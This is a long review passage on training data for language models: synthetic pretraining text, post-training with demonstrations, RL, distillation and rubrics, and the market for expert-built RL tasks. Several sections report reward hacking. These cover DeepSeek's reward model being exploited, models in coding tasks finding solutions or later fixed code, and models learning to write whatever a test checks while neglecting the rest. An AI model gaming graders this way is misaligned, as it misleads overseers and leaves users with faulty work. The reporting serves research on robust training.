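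Kang and colleagues present their results as evidence against some predictions of model collapse, at least for a single round of training. They didn't train a second generation of models, so they couldn't test the decline that Shumailov and colleagues describe. Dohmatob's theorem assumes that the human training data and the test data come from the same source. Kang and colleagues measured error on collections such as Wikipedia and parts of The Pile, an older mixed dataset, rather than on more of the same web crawl, so their results don't contradict the theorem. Their poor results for textbooks, however, look like what the theory predicts for text with a persistent bias.

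*BeyondWeb* reports larger gains on benchmark tests. DatologyAI compared synthetic datasets by mixing each with RedPajama, a lightly filtered web dataset, so that synthetic text made up 40% of the training tokens. After 180 billion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with BeyondWeb averaged 63.7% on 14 tests, compared with 56.6% for RedPajama alone and 61.1% for the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC. It reached RedPajama's final score 7.7 times faster and Nemotron-CC's 2.7 times faster.

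These figures come from DatologyAI's evaluation of its own product, and the comparison with RedPajama isn't entirely fair. DatologyAI made BeyondWeb from a carefully selected part of DCLM, so better source pages may account for some of the seven-point gain. The comparison with Nemotron-CC is more informative, since Nvidia's synthetic text also came from high-quality pages. Cosmopedia was also at a disadvantage because it has only about 27 billion tokens, so filling 40% of the smallest model's trillion-token run required about 15 passes over it.

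*It's All Training* (2026) makes the boldest claim for purely synthetic training. It introduces SYNTH, an open dataset that replaces the separate stages of training with one. A model with 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH could answer questions without post-training. The same model trained on web data gave no valid answers before post-training and was still more than ten percentage points behind afterwards. Leaving worked reasoning out of the synthetic data lowered scores by up to ten points on some tests.

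That result doesn't necessarily contradict Kang's finding that synthetic text alone is no better than web text, because the two projects measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict text from many sources, while SYNTH's developers wrote training data for a small model meant to answer questions. Training such a model on a web crawl wastes much of its limited capacity on adverts and opening hours. The main comparison was also with web data alone, so it doesn't show whether mixing SYNTH with good human text would have worked better.

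Mixing web and synthetic text remains the safer choice for a general model. In Kang's experiments, adding web text to any kind of synthetic text gave clearly better results than using the synthetic text alone. Even a purely synthetic dataset depends indirectly on human writing, because the models that generated it learned from human text.

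## Experiments on how much human input post-training needs

In 2022, people wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers used to train a base model into an assistant. Models now do most of that work, and people mainly supply problems, ways to score attempts, and small sets of corrected examples. How much further human input can shrink depends largely on whether a program can check a model's output and whether training in one field improves the model in others.

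### Demonstrations and ratings

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. They wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and, for about 33,000 prompts, ranked between four and nine model answers. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million. The reinforcement learning (RL) stage used another 31,000 customer prompts, which needed no human labels because a reward model scored the answers.

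This was enough for the contractors to prefer an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Matching the examples to real use mattered more than their number. The team also trained two versions of GPT-3, each on about a million examples from a different public collection of language tasks, and both did slightly worse than the version trained on the 13,000 demonstrations. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, but these tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests. The ratings were also noisy, since two contractors agreed on the better answer only 73% of the time.

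*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how few demonstrations post-training needs. The researchers trained a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens, and named the result LIMA. They took 750 of the examples from question-and-answer forums and other websites, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers then compared different models' answers to 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that demonstrations mainly teach it how to style its answers.

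The prompts were mostly everyday requests, such as planning a trip, so LIMA is better evidence about chat than about hard problems. In tests with a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers both helped, while more examples of the same kind added little. Adding thirty example conversations greatly improved LIMA's handling of longer exchanges, which its training data had lacked. The Olmo 3 team used 2.25 million demonstrations, many of them worked solutions to maths and coding problems, which suggests that developers who want more than a good chat style still find large collections worthwhile.

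### A model as the rater

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model do part of the repetitive work of ranking answers. They wrote 16 short principles about avoiding harm. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggests an app. It then criticises that answer as an invasion of privacy and rewrites it as a refusal. The team trained a model on rewritten answers like this one. They then had a model compare pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle, and used its choices in place of human ratings of harmlessness.

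The model supplied 182,831 comparisons in this way, replacing one kind of human label, but people still supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. People had also written 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote another 140,335 after seeing a few examples.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human ratings, but the comparison wasn't entirely fair, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The people who gave the older ratings had often preferred evasive answers, while the workers who judged the finished models were told to prefer answers that engaged with the request. Written principles make this kind of change in standards easier, because Anthropic could edit a sentence and rerun the model instead of collecting tens of thousands of new ratings. However, too much training on the model's judgments made the assistant overly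 harsh and led it to add stock reassurances to its answers.

By 2025 developers were using models to judge helpfulness too. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, averaged the results, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. This produced 66,000 pairs for training the reward model. The Olmo team made 200,000 pairs for its reasoning model without any judge, as the first section described.

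### Problems without worked solutions

When a program can check answers, post-training can leave out human demonstrations as well as human ratings. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pre-training to RL. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program rewarded correct final answers and use of a required format. The team avoided reward models at this stage because it had found that heavily trained models learn to exploit them.

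People still supplied much of the material. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 problems: 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in coding, 15,000 in logic and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. The report's figures for the length of training imply a larger set of about 208,000. Many problems came from exams, programming contests and the web, while the team generated some of the logic puzzles automatically. Each problem needed a reference answer or a set of tests. The team left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

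R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised it to 86.7%. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million attempts, so each human problem yielded dozens of scored examples. DeepSeek puts the cost of renting chips for this run at $202,000, excluding pre-training and collecting the problems.

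The claim that R1-Zero needed no demonstrations applies only to post-training. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of maths and code. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model's training data therefore probably included many worked solutions, some of them from OpenAI's models.

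To test whether exposure to reasoning models' output explained the result, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model released before the first reasoning models. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the version trained to follow instructions. RL can thus produce real gains without that exposure, although 22.3% is far below R1-Zero's score. The base model's ability matters too, since DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement when it tried RL on two other small models early on.

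### Why demonstrations came back

R1-Zero was good at competition problems, but it mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, its reasoning was difficult to read, and it was weak at writing and following instructions. For the final R1, DeepSeek added demonstrations back into training.

Models wrote most of the demonstrations used to train DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people rewrite some of the reasoning in a more natural style. Another model then imitated those examples to produce more, and people checked the results. This produced the first few thousand demonstrations. After a round of RL, DeepSeek built a larger set of about 800,000. Roughly 600,000 were solutions that the partly trained model had written and that had passed a correctness check. The other 200,000 covered writing, factual questions, translation and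 similar tasks, and some came from the data for an earlier model.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the first demonstrations | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The first demonstrations greatly improved instruction-following but lowered the model's mathematics score by 19 points. Later training reversed that drop, but the science score never fully returned to R1-Zero's level. Demonstrations mainly made R1 more useful in conversation and did little to improve skills that a program could check.

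Later RL with a reward model accounted for much of the improvement on open-ended requests in R1, which is now an old model. DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led to reward hacking. In one run, the reward model's scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. For tasks without a reliable grader, DeepSeek therefore relied on human annotation and only a few hundred steps of RL.

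### Copying a stronger model

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models made by other companies. The examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 6,000 times as many as LIMA's. To test whether a small model does better by imitating R1 or through its own RL, DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. One copy was trained on R1's examples and the other with more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, code and science problems.

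| Test | RL on the 32B model | Distillation from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation scored higher on every test, without any RL on the smaller model. In RL, a model can learn from a good solution only after it happens to produce one, and the only feedback is whether the answer was right. A demonstration shows the whole solution, including approaches that the smaller model might rarely find. The experiment compares distillation with only one early RL recipe, so the size of the gap may not hold for later methods.

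A follower can therefore skip much of the exploration that the leader did. It still needs a leader to copy, and none of the models that DeepSeek distilled matched R1 on these tests. Their smaller size may be part of the reason, but imitation also gives a model no direct way to learn what its teacher can't do. DeepSeek says that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

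The most advanced developers can nonetheless train on their own models' output if a grader removes most of the mistakes, as with the checked synthetic data in the previous section. An earlier version of R1 wrote the 600,000 solutions in R1's training data, and a grader filtered them. Copying without a grader can spread ability between models and make it cheaper to run, but it won't produce a model better than the best existing one.

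### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether RL on checkable answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often. If RL adds no new abilities, developers would have to cover every skill in pre-training or demonstrations.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, approached this by giving each model many tries. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability *p* each time,

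*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ*

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. RL then raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average score on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, falls from about 86% to 50%, because the base model had a 72% chance of solving the second problem at least once in that many attempts.

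Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest solvable problems in a school maths dataset, and found valid reasoning from the base model for 24 of them. Results were similar on programming problems, where guessing is almost useless. Distilled models, by contrast, could solve problems that their base models couldn't.

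The way RL weights attempts helps explain why this can happen. DeepSeek's version of the formula from the first section also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its weight is nearly 4, compared with 1 for each success when half succeed, so training strongly reinforces a rare solution. But for a problem with a 1% success rate, all 16 attempts fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. Meanwhile, training on easier problems can make the rare solution even rarer. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the problems most in need of new reasoning provide no signal, and that a curriculum, a planned progression of training tasks, can take a model beyond the limits of its base model.

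*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a split in the research, with some studies finding that pass@k falls after RL and others that it rises substantially. It sides with the second group and argues that RL creates new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will complete the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but its full solutions would have been too rare for anyone to see.

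This makes the disagreement partly about definitions, since greater reliability at small steps can amount to a new ability on long tasks. The experiments by Yue and colleagues are also weak evidence about the most advanced models. Most of their maths models had trained on two fairly easy datasets, and the researchers expected RL to do better at larger scale and with tasks that have many steps. Still, if a model has no example of some necessary fact or step, RL has nothing to reinforce. For example, a model can't learn a tax office's unwritten filing rules by practising unless the environment reveals them.

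### Whether practice carries over

If training in one field improves skills in others, fewer skills need data of their own. R1-Zero is a rough first test of this, because its RL covered only maths, code, science and logic. It scored 68.9% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam on subjects from physics to law, compared with 64.4% for its base model. That gain is small next to its 62-point gain in competition mathematics. DeepSeek found that the finished R1 scored higher than the company's earlier model V3 in every subject on the exam, with particularly large gains in science and mathematics. But R1 had also trained on general demonstrations, so this comparison doesn't show that RL on maths and code caused the gains in law. Answering exam questions on law is also very different from doing legal work.

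Controlled experiments vary the subject a model is trained on and keep the rest of the method the same. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that RL on maths improved puzzle-solving but often made models worse at coding. RL on code helped with most other subjects when the model had already learned to follow instructions. When training started from a base model, the model carried the rigid format of the coding data into its responses on other subjects, and the scoring program often couldn't find the answer in them. Low scores on other subjects may therefore sometimes reflect the format of the responses rather than a failure to transfer skills.

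*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separates the effect of the prompts a model practises on from the effect of the kind of reward it receives. RL on ordinary chat prompts, scored by a reward model, improved maths and code nearly as much as RL on maths problems with checked answers. This suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from learning new mathematics, which fits the view that RL makes existing ability more dependable. Transfer from maths to chat was weaker, and the paper recommends open-ended prompts as an efficient way to improve both kinds of work. The experiments used small models and didn't include long tasks with tools.

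More recent work does look at long tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) applied RL to Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code with 1,700 expert-built tasks. Scores rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on all six outside benchmarks. They also rose when the model worked through two pieces of software it hadn't used in training, a sign that it had learned more than the habits of one setup. The paper argues that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned from the training how to finish work.

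The largest gain was on projects that take several hours, where the number of completed tasks rose from one to five out of 20, which is too few to measure the effect precisely. The 14.6-point gain on a test of command-line work is relative to a published score, so part of it may come from differences in how the two tests were run. The study also has only one training run. But 1,700 tasks is a small number, and they would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million at the prices Barber and Denain's interviewees quoted.

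*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports transfer from office work to programming, and also attributes the effect to how the model behaves. A model that has learned to check its work before handing in a spreadsheet might do the same with a program. This is more encouraging for developers than Forethought's judgment that transfer from RL is still fairly limited. However, general working habits are the part of a job most likely to carry over. Practice at coding could teach a model to double-check a contract, but not how a court in a particular country would interpret one of its clauses.

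None of these studies set out to test research judgment, such as knowing which experiment is worth running. That is hard to test because the value of a research decision may not be clear for months. For other work, the most likely interpretation is that developers need some data for each field, but less of it as models learn better general habits. If each of 1,000 occupations needed its own 1,700 tasks at $1,000 each, the total would be $1.7 billion, but it would be much lower if training on one occupation helped a lot with others.

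### Scoring work without a single right answer

Fields that do need their own tasks often have no answer that a program can check. For example, a letter advising a small business on a late tax return can be good in many ways. Developers increasingly score such work with a rubric, which is a checklist for one task. The rubric for this letter might require the correct deadline, an estimate of the penalty, a question about earlier returns, and no invented rules. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes the basic method, in which a judging model scores each attempt against the rubric and RL uses the score. This training improved results on both rubric-scored tests and tasks with checkable answers.

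Writing a rubric makes better use of an expert's time than rating answers, because a rubric can score every attempt a model makes at the task. InstructGPT's contractors had to read and rank particular answers. Rubrics also allow partial credit, which helps on hard tasks where every attempt might fail a pass-or-fail test. With four equally weighted items, one faulty letter might score 0.25 and another 0.75, so training can favor the better one. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses expert guidance to provide this more detailed kind of reward.

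Rubrics are also useful where a correct answer exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone. Another project used rubrics to penalise faulty maths reasoning that a check of the final answer would have accepted. The survey also covers an experiment with expert-written rubrics for complicated instructions, in which models of 4 to 235 billion parameters improved on agent tests they hadn't trained on. That suggests some of what experts put into a rubric carries over to other tasks.

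The judging model is the weak point. It can misread an answer, and a model under training may learn to mention every item on the list without giving good advice. Splitting a judgment into small questions should make such mistakes less common than asking for an overall score, but DeepSeek's trouble with its reward model is a reason not to assume that long training is safe. The rubric can also leave out something important, because an expert who knows from experience which clients will ignore a letter may never think to write that down.

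Models can write rubrics too. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model combines several of its own attempts at a question into a reference answer, then turns that answer into a rubric. For two of the three models tested, training with these rubrics worked about as well on medical questions as training with rubrics written by physicians. For all three, it worked better than asking a judge directly whether an answer matched the reference. RL with the rubrics also worked better than imitating the reference answers. A Llama model scored 0.38 with RL and 0.28 with imitation.

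This is good evidence that experts don't have to write every rubric, at least on subjects that models already know well. A model that doesn't know about a drug interaction is unlikely to include it in a rubric, however many attempts it combines. The researchers no longer needed doctors for the training, but they still relied on doctors' work to find out whether it had succeeded, because the questions came from HealthBench, a test that scores answers against physicians' rubrics.

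## Interviews with the people who make expert data and training environments

Developers rarely publish the tasks they use for reinforcement learning (RL), and most companies that build tasks for them also keep the work private. The fullest account comes from interviews that Barber and Denain published in Epoch AI's newsletter in early 2026. They spoke with nine people on calls and got written answers from nine more. Some worked at start-ups that build RL environments, and others at leading AI developers or newer, smaller ones. Another four people checked the findings.

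The interviewees are anonymous, the article doesn't give the number from each group, and some interviewees sell the products they describe. Founders have an interest in saying that good tasks are scarce and worth paying for, and few of them see much of the market. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 companies like theirs, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and at most three main customers. The interviews are therefore better evidence on points where buyers and sellers agree, such as the usual price of a task, than on what limits the industry.

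### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants a model that can check employees' expense claims. The example is invented, but people in the industry describe these kinds of steps.

The builders first choose work that customers value and that someone can score, such as expense claims. One founder expected demand for office tasks like this to "explode" in 2026, while another interviewee thought demand for maths tasks might be shrinking.

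Engineers build copies of the expense system, a mailbox and a spreadsheet program for the model to use. The copies have to behave like the originals. A researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many vendors have AI write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

Next, the builders fill the software with receipts, emails and a travel policy. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from summer 2026, Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data vendor Mercor, describes how lawyers did this for a legal environment. The lawyers took a scenario from a real project and outlined every message and document a lawyer would have had, down to the file sizes. Models then helped write the documents.

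An expert writes the prompt, which might be "Reject any claim that breaks the travel policy." Suppose the company raised its hotel limit halfway through the month and announced this only in an email. Mentioning the change in the prompt would make the task too easy, but leaving the email out of the mailbox would make it impossible. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a 2026 discussion among staff at Mechanize, which builds coding tasks, Ege Erdil says that a list of exact requirements made a useful task a year earlier. Models now follow such lists too well to learn much from them, so builders need tasks that also require some judgment.

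The expert also writes the grader. A program can check the claims the model rejected against the correct list, and a judging model can use a rubric to score the reasons. Mercor tests its rubrics by having a model attempt the task ten times. People and other models then check whether the scores match the quality of the work.

A second expert now solves the task without seeing the answer, which the industry calls a blind solve. If she finds the email and rejects the same claims, the task is at least possible. If she doesn't, a document may be missing, the policy may be unclear, or the first expert may have made a mistake. This check matters most when every model fails, because the task could then be either very hard or broken.

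For coding tasks, a program can do part of the checking. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that turns public code changes into tasks. It keeps a change only if at least one test fails before the change, all the failing tests pass after it, and every other test still passes. This and other filters reduced 450,000 changes to 21,336 tasks, or about one in 21. The tests confirm that a solution exists, but not that the instructions contain enough information to find it.

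Finally, the builders look for ways a model could cheat. If the grader checks only the bad claims, a model can pass by rejecting every claim. It might also find the answer list in a folder. In coding tasks, models have searched for the solution or opened a later version of the code that already contained the fix. One founder said preventing this takes "many many iterations". Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

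### Setting the difficulty

A model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so builders need to know how often at least one attempt in a group will succeed. The table shows this rate, calculated with the pass@k formula from the previous section.

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% | 92% |
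| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% | over 99% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Foody prefers tasks that a model fails on a single try but solves once or twice in 16 (about 6% to 12%). The right difficulty therefore depends on how many attempts a developer can make. A task with a 2% pass rate is useful to a company that makes 64 attempts, but a company that makes eight will get no signal from it 85% of the time.

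The builders can make the expense task harder by adding more claims or a second policy change, or easier by adding a hint. They also need tasks of varying difficulty. One interviewee suggested including tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because a model that practises on the easier ones may start to solve the harder ones. This works best if the tasks share skills, so a researcher advised against building a collection of unrelated tasks.

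A developer might retire a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. The model could still learn something from it, since a group of eight attempts would include at least one failure 94% of the time, but the compute would probably be more useful on harder tasks. The Olmo team used a similar limit of 62.5%.

A retired task keeps some of its value. Developers can use successful attempts at it as demonstrations, and one founder said companies behind the frontier are often more interested in demonstrations than in RL, which is difficult to run at large scale. Developers can also reuse the copied software for new tasks.

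### What a task costs

Interviewees on both sides of the market agreed that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, the range given in the first section. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but rarely does. By summer 2026, Foody was giving a wider range of $50 to $10,000, with $2,000 as an example for a law task.

Labour can make up much of the price. In Foody's example, an expert spends ten hours on a task at $150 an hour, which costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. At that wage, $200 buys 80 minutes, which leaves little time to write a careful grader. If a second expert took five hours to solve the task blind, that would add $750.

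The software is a separate cost. Kourabi and Patel report about $20,000 for a copy of a website, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. One copy may support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the $20,000 copy adds about $67 to the cost of each task and the $300,000 copy adds about $1,000. A code repository is much cheaper to set up, but builders often use each one for a single task.

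Two founders independently said that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The task is the same, but the buyer's competitors can't train on it. High prices can therefore reflect competition between developers as well as the difficulty of the work.

Exclusivity also means several companies may pay for nearly the same task. According to Foody, newer developers mostly avoid this by buying ready-made collections that Mercor sells to many customers. Larger developers increasingly build tasks themselves, which spares them the vendor's margin and keeps their training plans secret.

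### How much compute a task uses

Mechanize argues that paying more for good tasks makes sense because training on each one uses so much compute. Its estimate of $2,400 per task, mentioned in the first section, comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*:

*500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 uses = $2,400*

Each attempt costs $7.50, so a group of 64 costs $480, and the developer uses the task five times across research and production runs. The three authors argue that buying a poor task for $100 is a false economy because it wastes far more than that in compute. They predicted that within about a year, developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

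Mechanize sells tasks, so it benefits from this conclusion, and several of the numbers look high. The 500,000 tokens per attempt were a forecast for 2026. In August 2025 the company was seeing about 100,000, which would bring the total down to $480. The $15 is what xAI charged customers for output from Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues use it because a developer could have sold the same computing time, but running the model probably costs less. They take the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, whereas DeepSeek reports 16 per problem for R1-Zero. With 16 attempts and the other numbers unchanged, the total would be $600.

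Erdil himself gave a different picture in Mechanize's 2026 discussion. He said that developers typically use an RL task only "a couple of times", so the compute spent on any one task is "kind of small". He was comparing these tasks with the ones developers use to evaluate each new version of a model. His colleague Stephen Yang said that developers buy RL tasks cheaply and in bulk and pay more for each evaluation task, which is close to the opposite of what Mechanize had predicted the year before.

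Results from Mercor also suggest a lower figure. Foody describes training GLM 4.7, an open model, on 1,800 tasks with about $500,000 of compute, or roughly $280 per task. The model's score on Mercor's corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the compute.

The difference affects how much a rise in task prices would matter. In the first section's example, a $1,000 task used $2,400 of compute, so doubling the task's price raised the combined cost by 29%. With $280 of compute, doubling the price would raise the combined cost by 78%. Expensive tasks are therefore a heavier burden for a company that trains one modest model than for a leading developer that uses the same tasks in several large runs.

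### Quality control

One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are easier to find than to manage, and called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck". Another said this difficulty kept their company from earning more. Larger orders need more checking. Foody says some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. If each task needed a five-hour blind solve, that step alone would occupy about 1,500 people full-time.

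Contractors who have AI write their tasks are a particular problem. A contractor paid by the task can earn more per hour this way, and the result may look professional. But Erdil says models are bad at judging which tasks are hard and what information a solver needs. Mechanize's staff say they don't know how a vendor with many contractors could catch this, since a model can't reliably check the work and a second contractor might use a model too.

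Mechanize has a commercial reason to raise these doubts. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) argued that full-time specialists should replace contractors, and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs at the company. However, a researcher at one of the newer developers, speaking as a buyer, raised the same worry with Barber and Denain.

Measuring the pass rate catches tasks that are too easy, whoever wrote them, but it may miss broken ones. Suppose a task asks for a new field on a web form, and the test checks for an internal label that the instructions never mention. A model can pass only by guessing the label, and RL rewards it for guessing well. Erdil thinks that models have trained on many tasks like this, and have learned to write whatever a test is likely to check and neglect the rest. For example, a model may build a pop-up window that saves text correctly,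 but closes and loses the text when the user drags the cursor past the window's edge while selecting words. Erdil bases this explanation on behaviour he has seen as an engineer, not on a controlled experiment.

Adding more tasks doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Yang points out that random grading errors tend to average out over many tasks, but a shared bias keeps pushing the model in the wrong direction. Hard tasks also need more accurate graders because when the model rarely succeeds, a larger share of the answers a grader accepts are wrong, as with checked synthetic data.

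In *The RL Environment Land Grab*, the abstract of a conference talk, the investor Zhan calls the environments that people make "gameable by construction" and prefers rewards from the physical world, such as the results of materials experiments. Those rewards would be harder for a model to game. But experiments take time, and no experiment can determine whether a model should have approved an expense claim.

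### Whether specialists are scarce

Peter McIntyre, chief executive of the training-environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits his work. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. It needs red-teamers, experts at finding weaknesses in models, and McIntyre said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire." He also warned that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

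This doesn't necessarily contradict the founder who said finding experts isn't that hard. Many accountants could write the expense task, but few people are very good at attacking AI models. Even in a large profession, many people may be unsuited to the work. Interviewees wanted people who use the latest models heavily and know where they fail, as well as people who know the subject. One said the best candidates were probably people who had created benchmarks that others use.

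Task writers also need to know what a model can reasonably work out from its instructions. According to Mechanize, this is difficult to learn because feedback is slow. A badly judged task may go into training and cause no trouble until the developer releases the model and users complain that it has become annoying. Researchers then have to trace a vague complaint back to the task that caused it.

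The two shortages are connected because a reviewer usually has to know as much as the person who wrote the task, so a lack of good reviewers is partly a lack of experts. Higher pay can quickly attract more lawyers and accountants, and vendors can train some of them to write sound tasks. But higher pay can't quickly increase the number of people with years of experience in a small field. This scarcity is likely to slow the supply of data for a few specialist skills long before it affects data for ordinary office work.

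### Tasks that models still fail

Even available experts may find it harder to write useful tasks as models improve. The Information reported that a linguist who helped train OpenAI's o3 model could think of three or four tasks a week that it couldn't do. With GPT-5, released in summer 2025, he could think of only one or two.

His pay wasn't reported with those numbers, but at Foody's $150 an hour, used here for illustration, a 40-hour week would cost $6,000. Each successful task would then have cost about $1,700 with o3 and $4,000 with GPT-5. This is one person working in one subject, and he may have used his best ideas on the earlier model. Still, the cost of each question the model can't answer includes the time he spends on questions it already can.

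Scores have risen quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions. According to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), its creators removed every question that a leading model answered correctly. Early scores were 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8% for o1, but by February 2026 newer models scored roughly 40% to 50%. Some of the gain may come from models having seen the questions, which are public. But if RL tasks get easier for models at a similar rate, builders will have to replace them often.

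Builders can also make tasks longer. Foody says agents mostly haven't trained on tasks longer than ten hours, and he expects developers to need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, a single blind solve would cost $15,000 or $150,000. Vendors could check parts of a long project separately, but they might miss mistakes in how the parts fit together.

However, it doesn't always take an expensive expert to find something models can't do. Mechanize gives models 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The models' programs usually start games correctly but do much worse once someone begins to play, because the models don't play the games when they test their work. So Mechanize grades the programs with button presses recorded from actual play. Yang estimates that a skilled player could record a complete game in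 about half an hour, whereas a model might use hundreds of dollars of compute and get no further than the first platform.

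## Company accounts and labour reporting on paid human data work

Mercor's customers paid it $614 million in the first half of 2026, and about 91% of that came from companies that build AI models. The Information found these figures in Mercor's financial documents. They are among the few hard numbers on what developers pay for human data. Most public information about the work itself comes from contractors who talked to journalists despite strict confidentiality agreements.

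### From labelling to professional work

The industry once relied mainly on crowds of low-paid workers who sorted and labelled data. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) reports that after ChatGPT came out, developers needed more knowledgeable people to rate chatbots' answers. A layperson can't reliably tell good medical advice from advice that only sounds good. Scale AI supplied many of these ratings. Surge AI, which its founder Edwin Chen financed himself, grew into a major competitor.

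The turn to reinforcement learning (RL) changed the work again. In an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) says that outside programming, models trained on ratings sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful, so developers began paying professionals to write rubrics. A Scale AI executive told Kantrowitz (2026) that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

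Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers in this supply chain. Some write rubrics, some grade them, and others write an ideal answer to a request or explain every step they took to reach it. In projects that Mercor calls world-building, a team of consultants or bankers role-plays a company for several days and produces a hundred or more documents. A second team then uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails.

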